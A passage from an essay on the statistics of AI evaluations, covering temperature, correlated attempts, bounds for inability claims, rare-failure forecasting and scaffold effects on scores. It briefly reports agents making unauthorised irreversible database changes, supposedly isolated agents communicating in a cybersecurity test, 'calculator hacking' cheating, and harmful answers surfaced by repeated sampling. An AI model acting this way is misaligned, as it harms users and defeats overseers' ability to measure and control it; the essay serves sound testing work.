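| Variance of p_i across tasks | 0.16 | 0.0225 |
| ρ | 1 | 0.14 |
| Effective sample size of 100 attempts | 10 | 44 |
| Standard error, claim about the pool | 12.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Standard error, claim about these ten tasks | 0 | 3.7 points |
| Tasks solved at least once, on average | 2 | 7.9 |

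The effective sample size is 100 divided by the design effect, 1 + 9ρ. For the last row, the chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p_i)^10. This is 0.999 for each of the two tasks with a success rate of 0.5 and 0.737 for each of the eight with a rate of 0.125, so the expected number of tasks solved at least once is 2 × 0.999 + 8 × 0.737, or about 7.9.

At temperature zero, the other ninety attempts add no information to the first ten. At the higher temperature they add some, but with only ten tasks the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/ρ, or about 71. The variance of a single attempt is 0.16 in both columns, but raising the temperature shifts most of it from differences between tasks to chance variation within tasks, which repeated attempts can average out.

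*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same shift in a real test of how well models reason about code. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from the choice of questions, while at 0.8 most of it came from randomness in the models' answers. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Many testers instead lower the temperature to get steadier results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this. Miller considers true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token, and assumes that at a temperature of 1 its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0, so the variance triples to 1/4. The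 correlation ρ rises from 1/3 to 1. The results now agree from run to run, so repeating the questions can no longer reduce the error.

Changing the temperature can also change the average score. If a model's chances of answering correctly at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1, its expected score is 67% at that temperature and 75% at temperature zero. Miller therefore recommends changing the temperature only to study the model at the new temperature.

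An AI tester can make a model's repeated attempts less alike by raising the temperature. An ecologist has no similar control over leaf bags at one spot on a lake bottom. But raising the temperature also changes what the tester is measuring. In the ten-task example, the average doesn't show that the higher temperature makes the model unreliable at two tasks and occasionally successful at the other eight. Tests at temperature zero would support a claim that the model cannot do those eight tasks, but tests at the higher temperature would not.

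### How much temperature matters in real tests

The pattern in the example is realistic. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how four open models' success rates on individual questions change with temperature. They typically sampled 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, on tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. For nearly all questions, the success rate either started at 1 at temperature zero and declined as temperature increased, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then declined.

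Some questions of the second kind have their peak at a temperature very close to zero. Orly and colleagues describe these as typically easy questions on which the model's fixed answer is wrong, but a little randomness is enough to produce a right one. A tester who used only temperature zero would record a failure on every attempt at such a question, so repeating it would not correct the mistake.

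Average scores may not show this. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures 0 and 1 for four recent open models on 1,094 questions, with everything else held fixed. The share of questions on which a model recalled all the required information changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. The research group Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models on 198 hard science questions. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant with so few questions.

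Wu and colleagues found that a model can solve different questions at different temperatures even when its average success rate is nearly the same. They gave four small Alibaba models 1,024 attempts per question at each of twelve temperatures, plus one attempt at temperature zero. Counting successes at any temperature, rather than only at 0.6, raised the share of questions the models solved at least once by an average of 7.3 percentage points across five tests.

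Part of that gain could come from making twelve times as many attempts. To check this, Wu and colleagues had one model attempt each problem from a mathematics competition 13,312 times at a single temperature. After they discounted lucky guesses, the model had solved no more problems than it had within 1,024 attempts. Spreading the attempts over many temperatures raised the share of problems solved by 6.67 percentage points, or two problems out of 30.

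Wu and colleagues' individual cases are weaker evidence. They present one problem as solvable at a temperature of 0.7 but not at 0.9, because the model solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and in none at 0.9. But if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about 13% of the time. Orly and colleagues confirmed that the best temperature differs from question to question, but also found that the useful ranges overlap a good deal. In their tests, the best possible mixture of temperatures had only a modest advantage over a single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts.

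Raising the temperature too far can stop a model from giving usable answers. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models on 50 questions from a demanding multiple-choice exam. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or never gave a usable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while wrong answers did not become more common. La Rosa had another model inspect a sample of the cut-off responses, and all those from one badly affected model at 1.3 were incoherent.

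Failures of this kind are very poor evidence of inability. La Rosa also ran four of the six fragile models with methods that discard the least likely tokens before each draw. The best method brought each model's score back to within six points of its level at temperature 0.7, so those models had not lost the underlying ability. A tester who raised the temperature to make attempts less alike could collect a thousand failures from a model that had mostly stopped writing sensible text.

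The safe temperature range also differs between closely related models. Two of La Rosa's models shared a base model and differed only in their later training, yet one lost 38 points and the other lost 19. Most default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0, below the temperature at which the worst losses appeared.

Testers do not agree on a standard temperature. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run the same science test and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 (in two of them) and 1.0. Some models also restrict the setting. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language test, notes that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero, and one of the 16 models that Zhou and colleagues tested did not let users set the temperature. Readers therefore need to know the temperature, as well as the number of attempts, to judge how much information the repetition added.

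### Temperature zero is not quite deterministic

The calculation that gave ρ = 1 assumed that only the random draw could vary, but on real servers something else usually does. Didenko and colleagues recount that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. Anthropic also warns customers in its documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs at that setting.

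This happens because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch varies with how many people are using the server, and it can affect the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies this variation in batch size as the main reason that answers differ.

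A change in the last digits matters when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that continues with "butter" at a probability of 0.500 and "eggs" at 0.499. A tiny shift reverses the order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such shifts in four models on several kinds of chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 moved much less. The researchers infer that models that give each chosen token a higher probability, or that write shorter answers, should vary less.

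Sources differ on how much this affects scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work in which accuracy at temperature zero moved by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test. *M-GATE* describes the remaining variation as limited to the few items on which a model gives two options almost equal probability. Both could be true of different tests, because a long answer contains many more of these near-ties than a one-word answer.

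In July 2026, the job-search company Indeed published results from running five open models on mathematics and biology questions at temperature zero. It ran the models five times per question, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and estimated ρ for the difference the instruction made. The ten estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.89, but each would have been 1 if conditions had been perfectly repeatable. Indeed had not specified which hosting company should answer each request, so some of the variation may have come from differences between hosts.

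These accidental variations are a poor substitute for sampling at a higher temperature. The tester does not control them, and attempts sent in the same minute may share server load and so may not be independent.

Testers who run their own servers can remove most of this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab used software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar method that slows the model by about 34% on average. The method also lets the tester set a seed for each request, so an attempt can be repeated exactly even above temperature zero. Each attempt needs a different seed, because reusing one would only repeat the same attempt. With different seeds, the attempts stay independent and anyone can reproduce them later.

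### When attempts share a cause or affect one another

Independence also fails if the outcome of one attempt depends on another, or if something outside the model makes many attempts fail together. Indeed lists caching and services that keep information between requests as things that would violate its assumptions. If a service stores its answer to a prompt and returns that copy whenever the prompt is repeated, ten identical requests yield one attempt and nine copies. Zhou and colleagues also assumed independence but could not check it directly, because they sent their requests in bulk and the providers did not reveal the processing order.

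A shared test environment can cause failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. An engineering post by Anthropic describes coding tests in which a tight memory limit ends the attempt while the agent is still installing software, before it has written any of its solution. Some models avoid this by using a leaner method, but a model that doesn't may fail every attempt under that limit. The attempts could still be independent given the limit, but they would measure success only under that limit. Running more of them would make that estimate more precise without showing whether the model could succeed with more memory.

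Faults in the connection to a model can also produce groups of failures. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same open models, some returned errors when they received too many requests, and others cut responses short. Epoch AI deliberately counted these errors as failures in that comparison, but in its regular testing it almost always makes sure no errors remain before reporting a score. This precaution is essential for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because an overloaded server could otherwise make a capable model look harmless.

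Memory links attempts more directly. Suppose an agent saves notes after each attempt and reads them before the next. It may learn from its mistakes, or it may keep repeating an early one because it recorded that the approach works. Either way, ten attempts in a row form a single history, so a tester who wants ten independent observations has to start ten histories with empty notes. But a real attacker would probably keep the notes, so a long series with memory may be closer to the threat, provided the tester counts the whole series as one attempt.

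Agents that communicate can pass on both solutions and errors, so one bad suggestion could spoil hundreds of attempts that look separate in the records. When copies of a model communicate by design, as in the budget experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the researcher can count each group as one unit. Unplanned contact is harder to handle. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had been communicating with one another. Starting each agent in its own session therefore does not guarantee independence, and a tester who relies on independence has to check network traffic and shared files for signs of contact.

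## What can thousands of cheap attempts establish?

In medicine and ecology, adding another unit is slow and expensive, and sometimes no more are available. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* describes two trials that could include only the family practices that agreed to take part. Extra patients at each practice may not make up for the missing practices. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters in each arm and a ρ above 0.079 cannot reach an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, even with infinitely many patients per cluster.

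Another attempt by an AI model takes only some computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests from each of five models, more than 15 million responses in all. New tasks take more work, because someone has to write each one and check that it has a solution. An AI tester can therefore collect almost any number of attempts, but only on a few tasks, like a doctor with unlimited patients at each of a handful of clinics.

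### A limit for the tasks in the test

Suppose a model attempts 40 hacking challenges 30 times each and fails all 1,200 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 95% upper bound on that chance would be 0.25%, by the rule of three. Some challenges are surely harder than others, but the bound still holds for the model's average success rate on these 40.

To see why, let p_i be the success rate on challenge i and p̄ the average over all K challenges. If the model attempts each challenge once, the chance that it fails them all is the product of the failure rates 1 − p_i. Numbers with a fixed average have their largest product when they are all equal, so

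(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_K) ≤ (1 − p̄)^K.

A model with success rates of 0% and 20% on two challenges has an 80% chance of failing both, while a model with 10% on each has an 81% chance. With m attempts at each challenge, both probabilities are raised to the power m, so the first remains lower. For the same average success rate, unequal difficulty makes total failure less likely, so a tester who sees total failure can use the formula for equal chances without overstating the evidence. This only requires the attempts to be independent given the challenge.

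The standard bounds can fail when attempts have unequal chances of success. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) lists several papers that wrongly assumed the bounds always hold. For a 95% upper bound, the only exception is when all trials but one succeed, so a tester who sees three successes in 1,200 attempts can still use the standard formula. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives formulas that are valid at any confidence level.

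A model with an average success rate of 0.25% could still solve one challenge fairly often. If its success rate on any of the 40 challenges were above 9.5%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing that challenge 30 times in a row. So 9.5% is a 95% upper bound on its success rate on the easiest challenge. This bound matters more than the average to an attacker who can choose a target. It would fall to 1% with 300 failures per challenge instead of 30.

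### Tasks outside the test

A claim about hacking challenges in general also covers challenges that the model has not attempted. For such a claim, tasks take the place of clinics, and the effective sample size is the Km attempts divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Because ρ is at most 1, the design effect is at least mρ, so the effective sample size cannot exceed K/ρ. The table shows how quickly the effective sample size for 40 tasks approaches that limit. The first value of ρ, 0.74, is the median that Zhou and colleagues measured for programming problems. The second, 0.21, comes from *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), a study of AI agents that damage business databases.

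| Attempts per task | Total attempts | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.74 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 200 | 51 | 109 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 53 | 169 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 54 | 190 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 54 | 190 |

At the higher correlation, going from 40 attempts to 40,000 adds as much information as 14 new tasks attempted once each.

Zhou and colleagues calculated this ceiling for 14 models. They tested the models on the newest free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website, as of March 2026, and used the site's own judge to grade the solutions. Unlimited repetition can divide the variance of a model's score by at most 1/ρ, a factor that ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across the models, with a median of 1.34. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so repetition could narrow the interval by at most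 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most.

They also calculated how to divide a budget between new problems and repeated runs. Five runs per problem is best if a new problem costs roughly 73 to 88 times as much as one generated answer. Their main reason for repeating runs is to estimate ρ, which takes only two or three runs per problem. The figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and most of its problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model. With more problems of medium difficulty, ρ would be lower and repeated runs would be more useful.

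### When every attempt fails

When a claim of inability rests on attempts that all failed, the data contain no information about ρ. Zhou and colleagues did not face this difficulty because their models solved some problems.

Two hypothetical pools of challenges, each with an average success rate of 0.1%, show why this matters. In the first, the model has a 0.1% chance of solving any challenge on each attempt, so ρ is 0. In the second, it always solves one challenge in a thousand and never solves the rest, so ρ is 1. A test of 40 challenges with 30 attempts each would produce no successes 30% of the time in the first pool and 96% of the time in the second. With a hundred times as many attempts per challenge, the test would almost certainly produce a success in the first pool. The chance of no successes in the second would still be 96%, because only adding challenges makes the test more likely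 to include one the model can solve.

Using a value of ρ from other tests is risky because published values differ so much. Zhou and colleagues found a median of 0.74, while Khurdi found 0.21 in one set of results and 0.12 in another. Khurdi also cites 0.48 from a different test of office agents.

Software can also report a correlation that the data do not support. In one of Khurdi's calculations, the estimated variance between tasks came out negative, which a real variance cannot be, so the program set it to zero and reported a correlation of exactly 0. Khurdi warns that this 0 is not a measurement. A tester who took it for one would count every attempt as a new task and get the bound that makes the model look safest.

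The cautious solution is to assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count each task once. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) compared the two ways of counting in a simulation of wrong answers. A bound based on one answer per problem kept its nominal 95% coverage at every true error rate from 0.55% to 5%, but the coverage of a bound that counted all the answers fell below 95% as the correlation rose.

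For the 40 hacking challenges, counting each challenge once gives an upper bound of 7.2%, provided the tester drew the challenges at random from the pool. One attempt per challenge would give the same bound, but only on the chance of success at the first try. With 30 attempts per challenge, the claim is much stronger, because the bound applies to the chance that the model would solve a new challenge from the pool at least once in 30 tries.

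### How many failures are enough?

Khurdi's main experiment shows what happens when testers run each task only once. AI agents worked on 20 tasks in simulated software for customer service and IT management, and a program compared the database before and after each run. The program recorded damage when an agent made an irreversible change that the task did not authorise, such as making a system change before an advisory board had approved it. The study covered nine models and 2,128 runs at a temperature of 0.6, mostly with 8 or 16 runs per task.

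No model did damage in every run of any task. Across the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development, a single run would have missed the damage 80% of the time on average. For three models Khurdi had set aside for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but it comes from five combinations, fewer than the eight the study's plan required. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. At that rate, a tester needs 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

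Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly common but not certain, so the 80% is not an estimate for ordinary work. The study measured what agents do rather than what they can do, but the arithmetic is the same for an ability that appears in one in six attempts. Khurdi concludes that pre-release tests cannot certify an agent. The results support this for single-run tests, but 18 runs are feasible and would usually have exposed damage as frequent as Opus 4.6's.

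Testers should choose the number of attempts based on the claim they want to make. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the question as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester picks a safety threshold p_0 in advance and assumes that the model's success rate is at least that high. The tester may conclude that the rate is lower only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be improbable at a success rate of p_0. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, this takes 299 straight failures, as in Kaur's example.

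Fixing the number of attempts in advance is inefficient if the tester wants to allow for an occasional success. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the true rate is 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of reaching the right conclusion, the tester has to plan 628 attempts and tolerate up to two successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test, which updates the evidence after each attempt and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Here it could stop after 326 straight failures and would need roughly 400 attempts on average. They report that the test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

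They also adjust for testing many capabilities at once. The simplest adjustment, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted risk of error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, the number of failures required for each rises from 299 to 528. They applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. These calculations assume independent trials, so a tester who counts 30 attempts at one challenge as 30 challenges will conclude too easily that the model lacks the capability.

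Kaur asks instead how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The tool is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, using 520 prompts, the size of a popular safety benchmark called AdvBench. If no prompt produces harm, the ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would now give the higher one a 44% probability. Halving the odds would take 1,386 clean prompts, and cutting them to a tenth would take 4,602.

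The evidence is weak partly because the two rates being compared are close together. But even when the alternative to a 0.1% rate is a model that never does harm, the ratio is still 0.59, so 520 clean prompts are only modest evidence. The same benchmark does well at higher rates, where 458 clean prompts are enough to cut the odds of a 1% rate over a 0.5% rate tenfold. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative is half as high, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds. For dangers that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

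### Users can repeat attempts too

Attempts are as cheap for a user as for a tester. If the true success rate is 0.25%, the upper bound from the 1,200 failed attempts, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a probability of

1 − 0.9975^1000 = 92%

of succeeding at least once. And that is for a user who spreads the attempts evenly. A user who found a challenge that the model solves 9.5% of the time, which the same results allow, would have a 99% chance of success within 50 attempts.

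To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, a tester needs to run about 58,000 tests, all of which fail. That is about 58 failed tests for each user attempt, however many attempts are made, so no tester can run enough tests to cover a model with millions of users.

The value of a single success depends on whether the user can recognise it. If one of 1,000 programs breaks into a server, the user can see at once that it works and ignore the other 999. But someone without training who collects 1,000 different protocols for making a toxin may have no way to tell which of them works.

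Users of a released model all have the same weights, so a tester who underestimates the model underestimates every copy, and adding more users does not average out the mistake. If those weights can solve a dangerous task once in ten thousand attempts, every user has that chance on every attempt, and a user who discovers a better prompt can share it with everyone else. Patients differ from one another, so a drug might cause a severe reaction in only one patient in ten thousand because of something unusual in that patient's body. Across a million patients, the share harmed will be close to one in ten thousand. Shared weights do make a model easier to fix, because a company that runs it on its own servers can correct every copy at the same time. The company loses that option if it publishes the weights.

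Angell and colleagues showed that repeated sampling can reveal many more harmful answers. They sent five small models harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing bank details, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

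This is weaker evidence about ability than about refusal, because the models could probably already write such emails. Another AI model judged the answers, and even rare errors add up over so many samples. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests.

Too few repetitions can give false reassurance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that failure-rate estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests that testers could stop at that point. This is reasonable for common failures, but an estimate that has stayed at zero for 50 samples is also stable, and the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

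Published reports may also omit the rate that matters to users. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts they found at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The share of such prompts is therefore probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. Readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses among the 1,640, because the report does not give the number of harmful responses.

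### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Since testers cannot match the number of attempts that users will make, some researchers try to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability p_i that query i produces the unwanted behaviour. If users send n queries and get one answer to each, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is

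1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

A few queries with unusually high p_i often account for much of this risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest p_i values.

They needed a way to measure p_i when every attempt fails. For most of their experiments they chose a fixed piece of text, such as a sentence with instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and calculated the probability that the model would write it directly from the model's token probabilities. This works even if the probability is one in a billion. They then converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p_i). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score increases. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to predict the score that only one query in n would exceed.

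They tried this on two Claude models and the base versions of both, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some misses were very large.

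Such forecasts do much better than a count of zero because they use how close the model came to the behaviour. But a tester can't look up the probability of breaking into a network, because no single text corresponds to it. Angell and colleagues use a method that works for any behaviour a judge can recognise. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original rate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method works for refusals because the alteration can suppress them, but it would not help with a skill that the altered model also lacks.

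Extrapolation also assumes that the test contains the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic, using it to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They point out that if one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can compensate for the absence of rare prompts from the test.

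Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model until its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so earlier tests of the original model no longer apply directly.

OpenAI has tried to make the test resemble real use as closely as possible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, which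 they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses and found in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved.

Even an accurate simulation can miss a rare failure. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations also provide little evidence about an attacker who spends weeks on one dangerous task.

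## How does elicitation effort change the result, and should scaffolds count as replicates?

Every bound in the previous section applies to one way of running the model. The 1,200 failed hacking attempts bound the model's success rate only with the prompts, tools and scaffold that the testers used. An attacker who spends weeks improving these may get a very different success rate from the same weights.

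A nuisance variable affects a study's results but is not what the study is about. In a drug trial, doctors' skill is a nuisance variable, and researchers average over it because future patients will also see doctors of mixed skill. Elicitation effort also affects results without changing the weights, but it differs from doctors' skill because attackers can try several scaffolds and keep the best one, as they can with fine-tuned versions of a model.

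### The best result and the average result

Let S be the set of elicitation methods that a claim covers, and let p_s be the model's success rate with method s. If the danger threshold is p_0, an inability claim amounts to

max p_s < p_0, taking the maximum over every s in S.

Suppose S contains four methods. The model always fails with three of them and succeeds 20% of the time with the fourth. The average success rate is 5%, below a threshold of 10%, but anyone who finds the fourth method has a 20% chance of success on every attempt.

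If testers try a random selection of the methods in S, the average success rate for that selection may be higher or lower than the average over S. The best success rate in the selection can't be higher than the best in S, and adding a method either raises it or leaves it unchanged. Trying a few methods therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum, but an inability claim needs an upper bound.

Reporting the highest score from several scaffolds adds an error in the opposite direction, because that score is partly due to luck. If three scaffolds are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will on average be about 0.85 standard errors too high. On a 90-question test with a true success rate of 80%, that is 3.6 percentage points. This error makes the model look more capable than it is, so it is the safer of the two errors for an inability claim.

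### Large differences between scaffolds

GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 of these questions with three scaffolds, aiming for three attempts per question. Starace registered the design and hypotheses before collecting data. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress. The third makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

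The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 28-point gap excludes attempts that ended early because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds, so the larger figure is probably more accurate, although the questions that triggered the fault may have been harder than average.

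GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Both gaps could easily be chance, since random variation would produce a gap between the highest and lowest scores even if all three scaffolds were equally good.

On the harder questions, the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from a structured scaffold, which contradicted Starace's prediction that the gap would shrink as models became more capable. The best scaffold also differed between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got its best score on the harder questions, 86%, by planning first, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23% on the easier ones that way, about half its score with its best scaffold.

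ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so differences between ReAct's scores and theirs may partly reflect the tools. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools, yet Gemini's scores with them differed by 11 points. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to limit costs, so all the scores may be lower than these models could reach. An attacker could change the loop, the tools and the reasoning together.

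The gaps are even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple puzzle games without instructions, where the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's own service. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with the same kind of change.

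OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again at each move. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

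OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later measured a bigger jump. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one.

OpenAI looked for a fault because the low score was puzzling in a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. People who test for dangerous capabilities may not find a low score puzzling. A low score on a bioweapons test is good news, so they have less reason to investigate it.

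### Small differences between scaffolds

Other comparisons found little difference. In February 2026, METR tested whether it had been underestimating models by using its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It compared each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time.

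To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold, in 14.5% of them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The commercial products may have done no better because their makers designed them for a user who checks in on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, even though no user was present. METR thinks that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could make both products moderately better. So the tie doesn't show that either model had reached its limit.

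Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two Chinese models on 50 programming tasks with three open-source scaffolds. For a given model, the success rates with any two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. With 50 tasks, 8 points is four tasks, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing that was the same for both models; one, for example, tended to get stuck in idle loops.

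*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports the smallest effect of all. Across 62,808 observations of six models, the choice of scaffold explained 0.4% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 19.3%. These benchmarks measured tendencies such as bias and sycophancy, mostly with multiple-choice questions, which require little or no tool use.

Even there, large effects on individual models largely cancelled out in the average. One scaffold splits each question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. With this scaffold, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 but rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Averaged over all six models, the change was about 2 points. The same scaffold lowered scores on other tests, largely because it removed the list of possible answers before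 passing the question on.

The large and small results are compatible, because many of the largest gaps appeared when one setup lacked something the model needed, such as its earlier reasoning or a suitable tool. Differences were smaller between mature scaffolds that all let the model work normally. If this explanation is right, the main danger for an inability claim is an unnoticed fault in the setup, and trying a second scaffold is a good way to find one. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold for this reason.

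The pattern has exceptions. Gemini's 11-point difference arose between two working scaffolds with identical tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's results by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

The choice of scaffold also mattered in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Scaffolds built for the task did better than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark of reproducing research papers' results, and in 11 of 12 on a benchmark of fixing software. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. A tester who uses one scaffold for every model will therefore underestimate some of them.

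### The same score at a hundredth of the cost

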